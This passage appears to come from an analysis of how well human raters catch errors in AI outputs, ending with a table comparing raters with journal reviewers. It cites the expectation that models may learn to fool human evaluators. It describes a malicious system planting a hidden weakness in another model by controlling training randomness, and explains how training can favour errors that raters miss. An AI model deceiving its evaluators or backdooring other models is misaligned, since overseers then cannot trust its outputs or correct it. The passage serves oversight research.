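Leike allowed for this possibility in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that material designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and he expected models to learn at some point to fool human evaluators. For example, a malicious system could put a hidden weakness into another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would see nothing wrong with the training code. One of Wentworth's commenters said that even in ordinary work, a writer can stick to methods they understand, while a checker must deal with whatever the writer chose.

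In most planted-error experiments, the experimenter chooses the errors once and does not adapt them to what reviewers miss. McAleese and colleagues came closer to doing so by having contractors try their bugs on an AI critic, which made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critic and the researchers to find. Training can repeat a similar process many thousands of times. Raters therefore probably catch fewer of the errors that survive training than detection rates for planted errors suggest, though those rates may be about right for a model's mistakes before it is trained on raters' verdicts.

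The table sets this against the other differences between raters and journal reviewers.

| Difference | Likely effect on detection | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More pay and time per item | Slightly higher | Weak, because the studies did not vary pay at random |
| Short answers | Higher for visible mistakes, little change for omissions | Weak, and many AI outputs are now long |
| Comparison of two answers | Higher if only one is wrong, little change if both share the error | Weak, mostly from calculation |
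| Access to code, data and sources | Higher if raters use it | Moderate |
| Hidden items with known answers | Higher for the kinds of error tested | Weak, mostly from other fields |
| Many samples from one model | No direct change, but developers can estimate the error rate | Strong mathematically, if the detection and false-alarm rates are right |
| Help from another AI | Higher when the AI is right, lower when it is wrong | Moderate in both directions |
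| Training on raters' verdicts | Lower for the errors that remain | Strong in theory, moderate for automatic graders, indirect for human raters |
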